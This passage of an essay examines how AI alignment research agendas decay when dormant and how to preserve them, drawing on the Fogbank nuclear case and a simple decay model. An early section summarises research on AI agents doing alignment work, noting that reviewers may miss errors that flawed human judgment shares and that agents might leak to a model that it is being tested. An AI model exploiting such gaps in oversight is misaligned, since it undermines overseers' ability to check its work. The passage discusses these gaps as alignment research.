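Resolution describes research judgment as tacit knowledge that people acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship. Its founders think machines can acquire it too, but say current models have less of it than the best human researchers. They want to collect examples of experts exercising judgment for models to learn from, though they admit it is unclear how to transfer this skill deliberately.

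Meanwhile, they hope to use theory to catch some of the models' mistakes. A false idea would then have to pass two tests, an experiment and a check against theory. Suppose that 10% of a model's ideas are good, and that each test passes 90% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Among 1,000 ideas, 90 good ones and 180 bad ones pass the experiment, so a third of the ideas that pass are good. If the theoretical test makes independent mistakes, 81 good ideas and 36 bad ones pass both tests, and the share of good ideas rises to 69%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the experiment, the share stays at a third.

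*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect AI agents to share mistakes. Agents often have the same training data and methods, so ten papers by copies of one agent may all rest on one false assumption. The paper's larger concern is tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one. If people train agents by approving or rejecting their work on such tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for, such as using a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested.

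Formal proofs should be less vulnerable, but they don't remove the problem. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), which describes agents that design algorithms and prove things about them, still found verification to be the main bottleneck. A proof could have gaps, or the program might not match what the agents had proved. Like those in the Kirgis study, the agents also tended to patch a flawed idea instead of replacing it. Checking a proof also doesn't show whether its definitions are useful.

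Resolution cites the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and accepts much of the concern it raises. (Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau are co-authors of the paper and members of Resolution's founding team.) The disagreement is mostly about how much theory can help and how soon. The concern is more serious for a revival than for an active agenda, because the people most likely to notice a subtle error have gone. An agent might produce years of plausible papers in a direction that insiders had quietly abandoned, because their collective knowledge was never in the archive.

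### A cutoff test

Researchers can find out how well a model would carry on their agenda while they are still there to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from completed projects and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. A version for testing an archive could go like this:

1. The assessor picks a cutoff date later than the end of the model's training data. She collects the agenda's documents up to that date and keeps published papers separate from private notes.
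2. She gives the model only the papers, with no access to the web, and asks for 20 next steps, each with a reason and a first experiment or theorem to try. She repeats this in a new session with the notes included.
3. She asks a few capable newcomers to do the same from the same documents.
4. She puts all the proposals into one style, removes the names and shuffles them. The agenda's researchers grade each one for whether it is worth doing, record their confidence and discuss their disagreements in pairs.
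5. The researchers carry out a few of the proposals, including some that they rated poorly.

The last step matters because researchers may prefer what they would have done themselves. She can also include research steps that the researchers actually took after the cutoff and see whether the graders rate them highly, but only if the graders did not work on those steps and so will not recognize them.

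Comparing the results with and without the notes would show how much the notes contribute. If the model wrote poor proposals from the papers alone but good ones with the notes, the notes would contain knowledge that the papers lack. If both the model and the newcomers wrote poor proposals even with the notes, the knowledge is probably in neither the papers nor the notes. If the newcomers did well and the model did not, the archive may be adequate for people but not for that model. Twenty proposals per group would reveal only large differences. Even if graders compared 40 pairs and preferred the proposals written with notes half the time, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

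Gillen's team at Resolution would be a good place to try this. Its members have published many essays and talks on concepts and trust, and some of their next steps are presumably not public yet. The team also includes several of the few people who could tell whether a proposed definition misses the point. If the agenda became dormant and they moved on, an assessor could still run the model on their documents, but she would have nobody qualified to grade its proposals.

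## Estimating decay and choosing what to preserve

Once an agenda is dormant, there may be nobody left who can say what it has lost. An assessor should therefore estimate the likely decay, and decide what to save, while researchers are still working on it. She should start from the scoring sheets.

### The four agendas side by side

Arb Research's annual review of technical AI safety helps fill gaps in the sheets. Arb estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on improving models' behavior in post-training. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), from the same project, gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and their short list of names for debate omits Irving, so the review isn't a complete count.

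In debate research, a second team has checked an earlier result. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one study accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might be. The speaker's team trained a better calibrated judge and found that debate still did better than consultancy. This supports the earlier result, but the second team had contact with the first.

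The essay *Agent foundations* suggests that many people don't "get" the field because it uses mathematical methods to understand something in the real world. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, a researcher who had worked independently since the beginning of 2022 compares the stage and scope of the work to starting a PhD program. This is weak evidence that independence takes years.

The table combines the sheets, with the confidence in brackets.

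| Measure | Interpretability | Agent foundations | Debate | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-free reproduction | Some successes with the tools, no clean test of judgment (low) | Any trained reader can check the proofs (medium). No clean test of the framing (low) | One small rerun with models, no exact repeat of a human study (low) | One success from public code and data (medium). No clean test of judgment (low) |
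| People who hold the skill | Potentially hundreds for the tools, presumably far fewer for judgment (low) | Probably thousands for proofs, at least five for the framing (low) | Unknown. The same few names recur (low) | Perhaps more than 500 for the procedure, unknown for judgment (low) |
| Decisions with no stated rule | Five of seven lacked a fully reusable reason in one investigation (low) | No measured share (low) | None of five in one study, or one of five after testing (low) | No measured share (low) |
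| Supervised time | No reliable figure (low) | About nine months before one team understood its mentor's aims (low) | No reliable figure (low) | No reliable figure (low) |
| Working materials | TransformerLens works (medium). Older tools probably need repair (low) | Papers are readable (high). MIRI withheld some work (medium) | Code is public for two human studies, but some older links are dead (medium) | Recent open recipes are public, company files mostly private (medium) |

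### A model of decay and revival

The table is too uncertain to supply numbers for a forecast. But a simple model with invented numbers can show how decay and the cost of revival come apart. Suppose that a fraction c of an agenda's capability depends on codified knowledge and a fraction k on tacit knowledge, with c + k = 1. Codified knowledge has a half-life of h years and tacit knowledge a half-life of g years. After t years of dormancy:

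capability retained = c·2^(−t/h) + k·2^(−t/g)

Suppose also that restoring a unit of codified knowledge costs 1 and restoring a unit of tacit knowledge costs 5. Here are three invented agendas after three years:

| | Tool-heavy agenda | Theory agenda | Theory agenda whose people disperse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codified share, c | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Codified half-life, h | 2 years | 20 years | 20 years |
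| Tacit share, k | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tacit half-life, g | 6 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Codified part left | 0.247 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| Tacit part left | 0.212 | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| **Capability retained** | **0.46** | **0.77** | **0.52** |
| **Cost of revival** | **0.89** | **1.05** | **2.29** |

The theory agenda decays less than the tool-heavy one but is harder to revive, because nearly everything it loses is tacit knowledge. If its researchers disperse, for example into jobs where they never use their skills, it still retains slightly more than the tool-heavy agenda but takes more than twice as much effort to revive.

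Changing a single input could reverse either ranking. The theory agenda would be cheaper to revive than the tool-heavy one if a unit of tacit knowledge cost less than about 3.6 times as much as a codified unit. The tool-heavy agenda would retain more capability if its code had a half-life of about nine years or longer, or if the theorists' half-life fell below about 1.6 years.

An assessor could estimate h by repeating the check on published materials. If 45 of 50 items that worked last year still work, 90% have survived, and the half-life is 1 / log₂(1/0.9), or about 6.6 years. Estimating g is harder. She could give departing researchers a set of research decisions and ask them again each year, but a changed answer might mean they had learned something. The share of decisions with no stated rule gives only a rough idea of k, since some decisions matter far more than others.

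### Why adding the parts is doubtful

The formula treats the two kinds of knowledge as substitutes. If every theorist had forgotten everything, it would still put the theory agenda at 27% of its former capability, although nobody could do the research. The error is smaller when code is lost but people remember how the experiment works, because they can often rewrite it.

If research needs codified and tacit knowledge equally, its capability may depend on whichever has decayed more. After three years, the tool-heavy agenda has 35% of its codified knowledge and 71% of its tacit knowledge left, so its capability would be 0.35. The theory agenda's would be 0.71, or 0.35 if its people disperse. In that case the two agendas would be tied, whereas the sum puts the theory agenda ahead.

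Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives another reason to doubt the sum. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and ending it as unraveling that network. Alignment agendas are much smaller, but their parts could depend on each other in a similar way. For example, if a company withdraws a model, the people who studied it lose their practice as well as their data.

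Losses also tend to come in steps. If five people hold a skill, each departure removes a fifth of the original holders, and one software release can break every notebook at once. The effort needed to recover tacit knowledge probably also jumps when the last expert leaves. Until then, she can teach a successor, but afterward the successor has to relearn the skill without her, which MacKenzie and Spinardi compare to reinvention. So a single multiplier of five could be too high early in a dormant period and much too low later.

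### Fogbank, a skill that was lost and recovered

Nuclear weapons production provides a real case. Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, an American naval warhead. The government closed the facility that made it, then decided in 2000 to resume production. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a 2009 Los Alamos journal article reporting that most of the people involved in the original process were no longer available. National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) staff reconstructed the process from historical records and needed a new facility.

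Re-creating Fogbank took years. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* reports that engineers had a tentative process in March 2007, but the material showed problems in final tests. In September the agency made Fogbank a major priority, but that effort failed too. The agency had a workable method after a year and another $69 million.

Poor records and retirements both contributed, according to a question-and-answer page from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The page cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, that NNSA had kept few records of the process. It also describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original, so a revival can succeed fully even if it is expensive.

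People disagree about how serious the loss was. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says the trouble with Fogbank was used to argue for designing new warheads, and concludes that NNSA only needed to put some emphasis on production. Supporters of new warheads had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, and Nuclear Watch, which hopes for disarmament, had a reason to play it down. But the work took several years and included a failed emergency effort, which suggests that emphasis alone wasn't enough.

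In the group's technical explanation, the key factor was an impurity. If the original workers never knew that it mattered, even careful records could have omitted it. The engineers could at least detect their failure through final tests, which someone reviving agent foundations would not have.

The model has no term for a new facility. For post-training, an assessor would have to add the cost of computing power, which could be larger than everything else.

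### Five ways to preserve an agenda

The costs below are rough guesses for an agenda with about ten researchers.

| Method | What it saves | Rough cost | How it fails | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained code and frozen models | Working experiments, with outputs for comparison | An engineer for a few days a month, plus storage | Code runs but gives different numbers, or a company withdraws a model | An outsider reruns stored experiments on a clean machine every year |
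| Records of failed attempts and rejected choices | Reasons that papers leave out | An hour or two a week per project | Researchers omit embarrassing failures, or successors treat an old failure as permanent | Newcomers plan a project with or without the record, and graders count the known dead ends |
| Exit interviews | Habits, doubts and unfinished ideas | Two or three days per person leaving | Experts invent rules or skip what seems obvious | A newcomer uses the interview to make past decisions, and the assessor compares the choices |
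| Two or more part-time holders | Judgment that nobody has written down | One day a week each, or 40% of a salary for two | They lose practice, or share the same mistake | Each one separately reviews work with a planted flaw |
| Periodic exercises by newcomers | Proof that the other methods work, and a few new holders | Two people for a month each year, plus grading | Insiders give hints, or the exercise becomes too familiar | The assessor changes the task each year and logs all contact |

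Storing a model is cheap. One with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, though running it requires suitable hardware. Researchers can store only the models they can download, so they would have to ask the company for continued access to the others.

Frozen code also eventually has to be rewritten for new machines. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists who had to convert old two-dimensional programs for Cray supercomputers into three-dimensional ones for a new kind of machine. They also had to use current physics to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s. An alignment archive should therefore include a plain description of what each program was supposed to calculate, in case nobody can run it.

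Elasky and colleagues show that a useful record of failures can be short. They report abandoning a form of debate in which both sides proposed answers, because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other. They also rejected some data sets for wrong labels and others because their models already solved nearly everything in them. Without these reasons, a successor might avoid both kinds of data set, even though the first would be usable if somebody corrected its labels. Stronger models would only make the second kind less useful.

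The record should also include a note on difficulty, as Collins proposed. His sample note describes a result that first took about 17 months and 165 runs, and now takes around seven two-hour runs.

Weapons programs have long used exit interviews and written histories to preserve knowledge. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described the Knowledge Preservation Project, in which scientists at laboratories in New Mexico and California were recording their know-how. Scientists at Los Alamos feared that without this record the country might be unable to maintain its weapons in 10 or 20 years. But Fogbank was made at a production plant in Tennessee, and the knowledge of how to make it was lost anyway. In alignment, the same mistake would be to interview the lead author of a debate study but not the person who trained the judges.

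A large archive can also be hard to use. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes a Denver vault holding hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings from the Rocky Flats plant, which made most of the plutonium cores still in American weapons. An alignment team's successors might have the same problem with ten years of chat messages, so the people leaving should mark the twenty or so documents they would read first.

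McMahon (2019), in slides on nuclear projects, includes tacit knowledge in what has to be preserved. Preserving it usually means keeping people involved. A comment beneath the study by Elasky and colleagues shows how quickly an experienced reader may find a weakness that newcomers might miss for months. Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 NYU debate study, worried that the team's scoring might favor debate because a lone consultant makes judges agree more often. The team checked and found that, on one set of programming problems, this tendency explained only about one point of debate's 14-point advantage. They also added a measure that is zero for a judge who guesses at random, however often she says yes.

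A skill is safer if two people have it rather than one, and they should work in different organizations. Someone also has to be responsible for the skill. Arb Research could not name a successor to OpenAI's Superalignment team, even though many people at the company work on safety.

Retrospective projects can combine practice with documentation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scientist Mark Chadwick led colleagues in new research on Manhattan Project experiments. They produced 46 papers, 23 of them public. The researchers were experienced staff at a working laboratory, so the project doesn't show what newcomers could do. Newcomers to an alignment agenda could attempt something smaller, such as repeating one old experiment each year and adding one new result.

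### Where the money would do most

The invented model also gives a way to compare methods. These are the reductions in the cost of revival after three years:

| Change | Tool-heavy agenda | Theory agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Double the codified half-life | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Double the tacit half-life | 0.20 | 0.47 |

For the theory agenda, almost all the benefit comes from keeping people in practice. For the tool-heavy agenda, keeping people in practice and maintaining the code have similar benefits, but maintenance might much more than double the code's half-life. Raising it from 2 to 20 years would save 0.38. An assessor should still divide each saving by its cost, since an engineer's time may be easier to buy than an expert's.

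### The case for letting an agenda lapse

Some agendas may not be worth saving, because their central idea may be wrong or another method may do the same job better. Some knowledge may even be dangerous. Ritchie studies how to make nuclear disarmament as irreversible as possible, and eroding tacit knowledge is part of that aim. MIRI worries that alignment insights might help people build more powerful AI, which is a reason to be careful about publishing some notes, whether or not the agenda continues.

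A fresh start may also drop old errors. Experts who train their successors pass on their blind spots along with their skill, and a log of their ratings would preserve both. For example, people maintaining the SAE work of early 2024 part-time might have kept teaching newcomers to improve reconstruction scores, while people with no teacher might have tried a simple probe first. If an agenda's questions are natural to ask, somebody may also ask them again without an archive.

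But newcomers can also repeat old errors. Without the list from Elasky and colleagues, another team could easily choose a data set with wrong labels. The argument for a fresh start is therefore a stronger reason to avoid training successors than to avoid recording failures, since newcomers can use the record to see where earlier researchers went wrong.

Preservation should also take less work than it is expected to save. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone will revive an agenda, and that good preservation would then save three years of a researcher's work. The expected saving is 0.3 years, or a little under four months. It would be reasonable to spend a few weeks collecting files, documenting failed attempts and conducting interviews. Having two people each work on the agenda one day a week would use up the whole expected saving in nine months, so it makes sense only if revival is more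 likely or the skill is much harder to recover.

Researchers who let an agenda lapse should write down why, including any disagreement among themselves. A successor has much more reason to revive an agenda that ended because of a forecast that may turn out to be wrong, like the one that led MIRI to close its team, than an agenda whose main method failed repeatedly.

A later group could get some of the benefits of a fresh start and still use the archive. Its members would first write their own plan from only a statement of the problem, then check the old records for known failures. With enough people, an assessor could give half of them the records from the start and the other half only after three months. If the second half found better approaches, the old researchers' judgment would have been holding the field back.
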